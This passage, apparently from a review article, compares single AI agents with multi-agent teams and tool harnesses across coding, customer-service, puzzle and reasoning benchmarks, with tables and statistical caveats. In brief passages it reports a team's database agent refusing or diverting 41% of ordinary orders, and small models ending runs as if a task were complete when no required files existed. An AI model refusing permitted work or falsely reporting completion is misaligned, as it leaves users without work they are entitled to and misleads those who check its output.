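| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 35 | 45 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 55 | 60 | 45 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 50 | 55 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 50 |

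The one exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth 5 points, and a one-task difference decided six of the 16 cases.

Taking the best of four teams also favours the teams, because the highest of four noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck. A user has to choose an arrangement beforehand. With the centralised team, the rule would have held for all eight models on SWE-bench Verified. But of the six models that scored below 45% alone on Terminal-Bench, two did better in the centralised team, two did worse and two tied.

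The check was also not independent, because the regression had already used these scores. Yang and Shi simulated checks of this size in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026). Such a check should get the direction right 74% of the time if gains fall with capability, and 60% of the time if they don't. A result of 15 out of 16 came up in 4% of the simulations with a real trend and 1% of those without one, so the check is weak evidence for the rule.

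### Testing the rule on customer service

Yang and Shi then tested the rule in a new setting, τ²-bench, where an agent serves a customer under a written policy and a second model plays the customer. The tasks cover an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the customer can also operate the device that needs fixing.

Yang and Shi compared the benchmark's standard agent with a centralised team of three copies of the same model. An orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. They used six models from three families and ran about 7,950 conversations.

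To keep the comparison fair, they gave each team conversation a single token budget shared by all its agents. It covered every token the agents wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other. The limit was four times the 75th percentile of what the single agent had used with the same model in the same domain, which came to 35,816 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash in telecom. A team was told to wrap up as it neared the limit, and the conversation ended when it got there. Tokens that agents read did not count. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on both would mostly have counted repeated prompts against the team.

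The team did worse almost everywhere. The main analysis covered 12 pairings of a model with a domain, and the average loss was 28 points (95% interval 12 to 44). Here are six of the pairings:

| Model and domain | Single agent | Team | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | +2.7 |
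| GPT-5 mini, telecom | 77.3% | 66.0% | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, retail | 80.0% | 25.3% | −54.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% | −80.7 |

The rule predicts that a team will help below 45%. Only the pairings in the first two rows are clearly below that, and the team lost in both. Without a token limit, the Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the GPT-5 nano team still lost by 10 points. The rule was right about all ten pairings clearly above 45%, but a rule that always chose the single agent would have been right about them too.

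#### Does the loss grow with capability?

In the table, the team's losses are largest where the single agent is strongest. Plotting a gain against its own baseline produces a downward slope by chance alone, so to test for a trend, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability by its single-agent accuracy in the other two domains. The slope was −0.41, meaning that a model 10 points more capable would lose about 4 points more by working as a team. But the 95% interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so the true figure could be anywhere from 15 points more to 7 points less.

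The test was this imprecise because results varied much more between pairings than Yang and Shi had planned for. By the capability measure, the models in the two pairings below 45% aren't especially weak. Flash-Lite averaged 78% in the other two domains, so its low telecom score reflects the telecom tasks more than the model's general ability.

#### The simulated customer

In the main experiment GPT-5.2 played the customer. When Yang and Shi switched to GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default, on three airline pairings, the teams' losses with the two Gemini models barely changed. But GPT-5 nano's single agent fell from 42.7% to 37.3%, and its team gained 10.0 points (1.3 to 19.3). This is the study's only clear gain for a team, out of many comparisons. The 7.3-point change in the gain could also be due to chance. If it is real, the choice of simulated customer can decide whether a team seems to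 help.

#### A flaw in the team

The orchestrator ordered changes to the database without seeing which tools existed or what arguments they took, because only the database agent had those definitions. The database agent carried out only 25% of the 2,744 orders exactly as written, against a standard of 90% that Yang and Shi had set in advance. It refused or diverted 41%, and many of the others named a tool that did not exist or used the wrong argument names. Yang and Shi later showed the definitions to the orchestrator in a small trial, which raised the share carried out exactly to 72% (13 of 18 orders), but they did not repeat the main experiment. Their results therefore apply to this team, and a better-designed one might lose less.

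In a control experiment, Yang and Shi gave a single agent the same token limit as the team and had it plan and review each action, as the team did. In telecom with Flash-Lite, it scored 36.0%, against 34.0% for the ordinary agent and 12.0% for the team. With GPT-5 nano, it scored 27.3%, against 32.7% and 19.3%. The extra planning therefore probably did not cause the team's lower scores. The cause could have been the division of work or the missing tool definitions, which this single agent could see.

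Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss. They made up 666 of the team's 1,950 conversations in the 13 pairings that passed the basic validity checks. The policy advisor was supposed to prevent forbidden changes to the database, but the number of wrongful changes fell only from 55 to 43, a drop that could be due to chance.

### The case for separate contexts

The best argument for teams is that models often get worse as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen (2026) build a simple model of this in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A single agent carries its whole history, so each step becomes more likely to fail, and they call the extra failures the *attention tax*. A team can avoid most of this tax by giving each stretch of work to a fresh agent that starts from a short summary, but it incurs a *handoff tax* whenever a summary leaves something out.

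They measure the loss at each step as −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the probability that the step fails. These losses can be added up over a chain of steps, and each is nearly equal to ε when ε is small. Suppose the loss at a step rises linearly with context length, by λ per token. Each step adds k tokens, a summary takes up s tokens, and each handoff adds h to the loss.

At step t, the single agent's context is k(t − 1) − s tokens longer than that of a fresh agent who has just read a summary, so the single agent loses an extra λ(k(t − 1) − s). Adding this up over steps 2 to L gives (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs). A team with a new agent at every step pays for L − 1 handoffs, or (L − 1)h. The team therefore wins when

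L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that works through a ledger of transactions. Each transaction adds 400 tokens (k), a summary takes 300, λ is 0.000005 and each handoff carries a penalty (h) of 0.02, or about a 2% chance of failure. The formula gives 21.5, so a team does better than a single agent once there are at least 22 transactions. The team does better still if each agent handles several transactions, ideally about √(2h/(λk)), or 4.5 here.

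If a model does no worse with a long context than with a short one, λ is zero and the team never wins, because each handoff has a drawback and no benefit. This is a reason to expect the gains from teams to shrink as models improve. In this example, a newer model whose accuracy falls half as fast with context length would move the break-even point from 22 transactions to 42. On a fixed task the team's advantage would shrink or disappear, but it could return if people gave the newer model longer tasks.

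#### Measuring the two taxes

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The LLM had to keep a running balance, and some transactions referred back to amounts from 3 to 12 steps earlier. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens for the next agent. The estimated loss per handoff was about 0.036, although the interval includes zero.

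From these measurements, they predicted how often each system would process a whole ledger correctly, leaving aside percentage fees, which go wrong automatically after any earlier mistake:

| Transactions | Single agent: predicted | Observed | Team: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team won at all three lengths, and the predictions were within 9 points. The model's predicted break-even point was 10 transactions, but Anchan and Sen ran no ledger shorter than 20, so they did not observe the single agent winning. They settled their analysis after the runs were complete, so the close fit is less impressive than an accurate forecast made in advance. The team wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly in its notes, and about the same number on the longest.

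A single agent could make the same handoffs by summarising its own work and clearing its context, as in the compaction described earlier, and would incur the same two overheads. This experiment is therefore evidence for managing context, and only incidentally for using a team.

The attention tax also depends on what fills the context. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems, and the same model's error rate stayed between 3.5% and 6%. Its formatting got worse, though. At the longest length, it left out the requested answer line 25.5% of the time, usually after getting the right number.

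#### When a team has something one agent lacks

A handoff can also lose no information. Anchan and Sen describe a system that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. It used a new agent for each step and passed on the complete position of the disks. For a run that long to succeed, the loss per handoff has to be around one in a million or less, and few real tasks have a state that can be written down so exactly.

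Private information is another reason to have a team. Anchan and Sen cite a theorem that a network of agents can't beat one ideal decision-maker with the same information. A team can do better if a member has information the single agent lacks, such as a confidential file, or if the single agent uses its information imperfectly.

### Which results conflict

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from two theorems that can both be true because they assume different systems. Tran and Kiela proved that a single agent does at least as well as a team with the same reasoning budget, but they assumed that the agent makes perfect use of its context. Tang and colleagues proved that the advantage of teams grows with task length. As Anchan and Sen point out, the team in that proof takes several independent samples at every step, has no token limit and faces no penalty for handoffs.

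The results on PlanCraft and the ledger also seem to conflict. Both tasks are chains of dependent steps, but teams lost on PlanCraft and won on the ledger. The difference in length probably explains this. Kim and colleagues' single agents averaged about seven turns, with a limit of ten, so their contexts had little time to fill up, while the shortest ledger had 20 transactions. Kim and colleagues' warning that teams do badly on sequential tasks may therefore apply only to short sequences.

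Yang and Shi's results conflict more directly with the 45% rule, because they applied it as a practitioner would and it failed in both cases where it predicted a gain. They tested one flawed team in a new setting, while Kim and colleagues took the best of four teams on tasks without a customer. But even in Kim and colleagues' own data, the centralised team's average score on Terminal-Bench was below the single agent's 34.4%, so a low single-agent score does not by itself mean that a team will help.

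The rule also fails in the other direction. On 20 transactions, the ledger agent managed 50% alone and the team 69%. Anchan and Sen also discuss an audit that tested a team designed by experts for a task with long price tables. The baseline was self-consistency, and the gain grew with the baseline score:

| Model | Self-consistency | Expert-designed team | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% | +0.5 |
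| gpt-oss-120b | 26.1% | 36.1% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% | +39.5 |

This is the opposite of capability saturation, which Gao and colleagues reported and Kim and colleagues later found too. According to Anchan and Sen, GPT-4o gained nothing because it often fails at the individual steps even with a short context, and a handoff can't fix that. GPT-5 could do the steps but got lost in the full tables. A still better model might handle the tables alone and gain little from the team, in which case the gain would rise and then fall as models improve.

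## Scaffolds for agents that use tools

One fault in Yang and Shi's team was that the agent giving the orders could not see which tools existed. A single agent also depends on what its harness shows it. A language model can only write text, so the harness turns some of that text into actions and controls what the model reads before it writes more.

### What the harness does at each step

Suppose a user gives an agent a spreadsheet of hotel bookings and asks which city had the most cancellations. The harness builds the context from its own instructions, the question, the name of the file and a description of each tool. The model replies with a *tool call*, such as a request to run a short Python script that opens the file. The harness runs the script and adds the output to the context. If the script crashes, the harness may show the model all or part of the error message, or retry without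 telling the model.

Many harnesses also prompt the model to write a plan and keep that plan in its context, or shorten old output when the context fills up. Some let the model hand part of the job to a *subagent*, a fresh copy of the model with its own context. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, the result passes a check, or the agent reaches a limit on turns, time or money.

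However capable a model is, it can't open a file or run a program unless something outside it carries out the action. It also can't recover text that no longer fits in its context unless something has stored it. But a capable model can plan, check its work and decide when to retry without instructions from a harness. The gains from tools and storage should therefore last longer than the gains from supplied procedures.

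*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a harness can do for a model. The agents had to download every page of a trade dataset from an unreliable mock service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest. In the original harness, a program handled retries, cleaning and submission. On the task with duplicated rows, seven models submitted identical data, all of it correct.

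When the models had to do these jobs themselves, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o scored 0.4 and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. The harness therefore made no difference to the four strongest models' scores but accounted for the full score of the two weakest. Part of this effect came from the models having to write out every row again. On other runs, Llama fetched most of the rows but submitted an empty file.

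Parts of a harness that run on the model itself can show the opposite trend. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviewed each step of an agent's work and could replace it. Compared with a harness made of ordinary code, this reviewer raised scores by 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered them by 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 for Qwen3.6-35B. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

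#### Which parts help

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added five parts to the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program. The parts that helped most reliably were dedicated tools for reading and editing files and subagents designed for the task, such as one that compares the new program's behaviour with the original's. Context compression and general-purpose subagents sometimes lowered scores. Together, the five parts added 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

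The way a harness reports errors also matters. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 pairings of models and harnesses and finds that models start almost all repairs themselves. The deciding factor is often whether the harness returns a failure in a form the model can use.

For very small models, the harness can determine whether a run produces anything. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses with four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters on 18 tasks that each required the agent to create files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the task were complete.

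Wang and Huang built one of the harnesses, Mingbird, around checks that reject false claims that a task is finished. When they turned off these checks, Mingbird's mean score changed by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance could explain each change. A simpler rule, which stops the model from repeating the same call, mattered much more. Without it, the smallest model's score fell by 0.41, and eight of the 18 tasks ended with no file.

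### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace ran the most direct test of whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used the 53 questions at Level 1 and the 86 harder ones at Level 2, and compared three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** one agent alternates between reasoning and acting.
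- **Planner-Actor-Rater:** a planner writes a short plan, an actor carries it out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a full plan without using tools, and then a fresh prompt gives the plan to an executor that has them.

Starace tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with built-in reasoning off. The same model played every role within a scaffold. Starace planned 6,255 runs, with three attempts per question.

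These are the scores at Level 2, in percent. A software defect, described below, ended many of the Claude runs early. Where two figures appear, the first counts those runs as wrong and the second excludes them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 / 50.7 | 22.5 / 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 / 74.4 | 59.7 / 71.0 |
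| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 / 83.7 | 65.5 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace measured sensitivity as the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. The prediction described earlier was that the three frontier models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would have smaller gaps than Haiku and Sonnet. At Level 1, the Claude models fit the prediction once the interrupted runs are left out, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap.

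Starace also fitted a regression that predicts success from the model, the scaffold and the difficulty of the question. Letting the scaffold's effect differ between models significantly improved the fit (p < 0.0001). But most other models gained less than Opus from the two scaffolds with a planner, so Starace describes the prediction as rejected in direction.

Stronger models didn't consistently depend more on their scaffold in these results either. GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct score at Level 2 but the smallest gap, at 6 points, compared with 17 for Gemini.

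The results also gave little support to two other predictions. Starace expected Planner-Actor-Rater to beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, it clearly did so only for Claude models. Starace also expected planning first to help with questions that come with documents, but found no reliable sign of this in the 16 such questions.

#### A different set of tools

Starace took the ReAct scaffold unchanged from an existing package. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool that used the provider's own web search where available. Comparing them with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, against 8.8 and 6.4 for the other two, perhaps partly because a browser needs several calls to do what a search tool does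 in one.

The fair comparison is between the two scaffolds that used the same tools. At Level 2, excluding interrupted runs, Planner-Actor-Rater beat planner-then-executor by 26.2 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. It lost by 10.9 points for Gemini and 4.3 for GPT-5.5. Only the differences for Haiku and Gemini are clearly larger than chance would explain.

The scaffold's effect shrank as the Claude models got stronger, much as Starace had predicted. The 28-point gap for Opus depends entirely on the ReAct score, so better search tools could explain most of it. But Gemini's result shows that a frontier model can still be sensitive to how a scaffold organises the work.

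#### A software defect

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's web-fetching tool began returning an error code that the company's published client software did not recognise. The next request failed and ended the run. Starace patched the software, but the problem interrupted 314 runs in total. All of them used Claude models in the two scaffolds with the search tool, and none used ReAct. At Level 2, Opus lost 43 of its 258 Planner-Actor-Rater runs and 53 of its 258 planner-then-executor runs.

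If these runs count as wrong, the gap for Opus is 14 points instead of 28, but this penalizes the scaffold for a fault in the client software. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That is doubtful, because the error arose after the harness had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context, so the affected runs were probably longer and harder than average. The true gap is likely to lie between the two figures. The choice also changes Opus's rank among the five models in Planner-Actor-Rater, which is first if the runs are left out and third if they count as wrong.

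### Eight scientific fields with the same tools

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold made almost no difference in their study of scientific agents. They ran GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds, ReAct and *structured tool-calling*, in which the model requests tools in a fixed format. The study had more than 25,000 runs across eight fields, including molecular simulation, circuit analysis and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

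The researchers built a statistical model that predicts success from the task, the scaffold and the abilities measured by their diagnostic questions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the model explained, the field and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

They conclude that scaffold engineering can't repair the weaknesses they found in the agents' reasoning. In 68% of the runs they examined, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. The small share for scaffolds is weaker support for this conclusion, because the two scaffolds were similar. Both put the model in a loop with the same tools, and neither added a separate planner or reviewer. The models also differed greatly in ability, which raises the share that differences between models can explain.

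A second experiment, in which agents continued from the opening steps of an earlier successful run, supports the conclusion better. In fields where the main difficulty is carrying out a known procedure, one or two such steps were enough to beat the baseline. In the three fields that demanded the most reasoning about unknowns or the widest search, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, up to the last step or two. A harness that supplies a good start would therefore do little for these models on such problems.

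### Similar pass rates, very different token counts

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source coding harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. It used two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, and limited each run to 15 minutes. The token counts include failed runs.

| Harness | Qwen: tasks solved | MiniMax: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
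|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

With the same model, the harnesses' pass rates differed by at most 8 points, or four tasks. However, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Each harness also tended to fail in similar ways with both models. Goose tended to stop without a solution, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

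The factor of 40 probably overstates the real difference. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A model normally rereads its whole context at each turn, and the instructions and tool descriptions alone can exceed 750 tokens. Most likely, Goose's counter left out most of this rereading, while the counts for the other two harnesses included it. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting probably contributed to the gap, but they argue that the ratio is robust to them. They cite a 65-fold difference in input tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 between two harnesses on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, so very large differences may still occur.

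A larger comparison found smaller differences in cost. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. Costs differed between harnesses by under 10% to three or four times, depending on the model. Rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as switching harness did. No harness was consistently best, but a few pairings of model and harness stood out. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

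Neither study tests whether the gain from a harness persists, because neither has a baseline without one. Vats and Golev's two models are also too close in ability to reveal a trend.

### Supplied procedures at maximum effort

Rodionov tested whether the strongest models still benefit when someone else writes their procedures. The main benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with a human reference.

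All the agents used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none received extra information about the games. The general agent's instructions were simply to keep working until it finished. In the stop-and-report version, the instructions said to stop and report any difficulty, after which an automatic program told the agent to carry on, without any advice. A third version added a script that restarted the level after each lost game, instead of leaving this to the model. The fourth agent was specialised for ARC-AGI-3. It sorted its records by level and attempt, had to keep a written account of how the game worked, and also used scripted restarts. The last column is the specialised agent's lead over the general one, in points:

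| Model and effort setting | General | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, xhigh | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, max | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 8.3 |

The gain falls from the top row to the bottom, but the rows differ in both model and effort setting. At xhigh, the only setting both models share, the specialised agent gained 20.7 points with GPT-5.5 and 21.4 with GPT-5.6-sol, so the newer model benefited from the procedures about as much as the older one. The gain shrank only when GPT-5.6-sol ran at maximum effort. There the general agent was just 10.4 points short of a perfect score, and the procedures closed about four fifths of that gap.

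The scripted restarts are the most surprising result, because the general agent already had instructions to restart after a lost game. Moving that decision into a script still closed a third to three fifths of the gap between the stop-and-report version and the specialised agent. Evidently, even a frontier model can know a procedure without following it reliably.

Each improvement also came with more computation. The specialised agent used 6.8 times as many tokens as the general one, weighted by price, with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times as many with GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort. Rodionov does not separate the effect of the procedures from that of the extra computation. The stop-and-report instruction raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but on Terminal-Bench its effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

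### Rankings and prices

A scaffold can also change which model looks best. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Yang and Shi used. τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, and the researchers changed nothing else. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
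| Structured tool-calling | 73.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Tool-calling with worked examples | 73.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Act (actions written as text) | 66.7 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| ReAct (reasoning and actions written as text) | 53.3 | 46.7 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in the Act scaffold and came last in ReAct, and its score moved by 26.7 points. However, each task is worth 6.7 points and was run only once per pairing of model and scaffold. In a repeat run of one pairing, Sonnet with structured tool-calling, the score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. The rank changes come from differences of one or two tasks, so they could easily be noise. The low ReAct scores are more convincing because all three models share them, but they are evidence about the scaffold and little evidence of which models are most sensitive to it.

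*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, used a much larger dataset, the public results of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover 18 models on eight benchmarks. Most models ran in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. On GAIA, pairs of models ranked in the same order in both scaffolds only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the ranking stayed largely the same.

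They also found that switching scaffolds could make the same accuracy up to about 100 times cheaper, and that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price and performance than models did. The second claim comes from a regression on the logit of each score, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. With only the benchmark and the price of the run as predictors, the regression explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding that of the model.

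This contradicts Ríos-García and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Stronger models usually cost more to run, so a regression that already includes price attributes some of their advantage to price rather than to the model. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues try to correct for this and warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, but their data cover too short a period to test this.

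### Why the results differ

The tools available in each condition explain some of the disagreement. Ríos-García and colleagues gave both scaffolds the same tools and found almost no effect, while the largest gap in the GAIA comparison coincided with a change of tools. Gains are often larger still when the baseline has no tools at all. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compares harnesses with direct answers on problems that require a model to reason over very long inputs:

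| Model | Direct answer | Best harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 38.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60% | 68% | 8.0 |

Taking the best of several harnesses for each model overstates how much harnesses help, and a poor choice could greatly reduce accuracy. On one task, finding pairs of equivalent programs, OpenCode reduced GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy from 44% to 0%.

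The length and openness of the task also matter, though their effects do not always go in the same direction. Hu and colleagues ran ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in mini-SWE-agent and in the more elaborate OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs a reported fault in existing code, the benefit of the elaborate harness shrank as models improved. Public results show the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where the OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 points higher with a stronger model. On ProgramBench and on open-ended work in whole code repositories, only the stronger models could reliably use the elaborate harness's extra features.

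The choice of harness does not always have a large effect on long tasks, however. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on 36 long AI research tasks, running each model in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in its developer's own harness. The models ranked in the same order in all three settings, and each model's best score out of three attempts varied by at most 0.035 across them. The study compared only capable harnesses, since all of them are complete coding agents.

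The range of models tested affects how important the scaffold seems. *MedicalHarness* (2026) covers 25 pairings of models and harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for another 12%, and differences between runs for the remaining 18%. On the tasks that tested memory, the harness accounted for 0.64 times as much variation as the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much when only the three main models were.

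## How the unit and the regression can create a trend

The experiments described so far mostly measure gains in percentage points and compare models that start from different accuracies. The same data can then show gains that shrink, grow or stay the same as models improve, depending on the unit of gain and the measure of capability they are plotted against.

### Three units of gain

Let p be a model's accuracy without the scaffold and q its accuracy with it. The gain in points is q − p. The share of errors removed is (q − p)/(1 − p). The third unit uses *odds*, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9. The change in *log-odds* is

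ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a scaffold takes a weak model from 50% to 60% and a strong one from 90% to 94%:

| Unit | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 4 |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 40% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.55 |

As capability rises, the gain shrinks in points but grows in the other two units. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) shows the same pattern on 100 GSM8K questions. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o mini from 86% to 91% and GPT-5 from 97% to 99%. GPT-5 gained fewer points (2 against 5), but chain-of-thought removed 67% of its errors, compared with 36% for GPT-4o mini. The GPT-5 gain is only two questions, though, and GPT-5 scored lower with chain-of-thought on the full benchmark, at 96.36%.

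Some papers instead report the gain as a percentage of the baseline score, which makes gains from a low baseline look large. *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (2023) reports increases of 183.3% and 57.4% on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The final scores were 3.4% and 10.7%, so the baselines must have been about 1.2% and 6.8%, and the gains about 2.2 and 3.9 percentage points.

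### Team gains on ChatGPT and Gemini

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, argue that teams of agents lose their advantage as models improve. They compare gains reported by the papers that introduced three teams, in a column headed "ChatGPT", with gains they measured themselves on Gemini 2.0 Flash. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with roles such as product manager and engineer. Self-collaboration divides programming among an analyst, a coder and a tester. The third team is a debate between three copies of a model. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the accuracies:

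| Team and benchmark | "ChatGPT" | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gain in points | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% to 87.7% | 90.2% to 93.2% | 20.7, then 3.0 | 63%, then 31% | 1.26, then 0.40 |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% to 68.2% | 79.6% to 80.8% | 16.0, then 1.2 | 33%, then 6% | 0.67, then 0.08 |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77% to 85% | 93.8% to 94.6% | 8.0, then 0.8 | 35%, then 13% | 0.53, then 0.15 |

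The gain shrinks in every row and in every unit, so the choice of unit doesn't explain this trend. But the older figures are unreliable. Gao and colleagues give the first improvement as 10.7%, although 87.7 minus 67.0 is 20.7, and the GSM8K improvement as 9% instead of 8. The 87.7% also seems to belong to another benchmark. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) reports 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, using GPT-4, not ChatGPT. With 85.9%, the older gain would be 18.9 points, still much larger than the gain on Gemini.

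The scaffolds changed along with the models. Gao and colleagues could not reproduce the original self-collaboration results, so they rewrote the prompts and dropped the tester role. The fall from 16.0 points to 1.2 could therefore come from the new model, the altered scaffold or both.

The original debate result was uncertain. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of 77.0 ± 4.2 and 85.0 ± 3.5, where the ± values match the standard errors expected from 100 questions. If the two scores are independent, debate's 8-point gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error. A plain majority vote, without debate, scored 81.0%. Gao and colleagues' result is no more certain, because another table in their paper shows debate scoring below the single agent on GSM8K, 93.6% to 94.0%.

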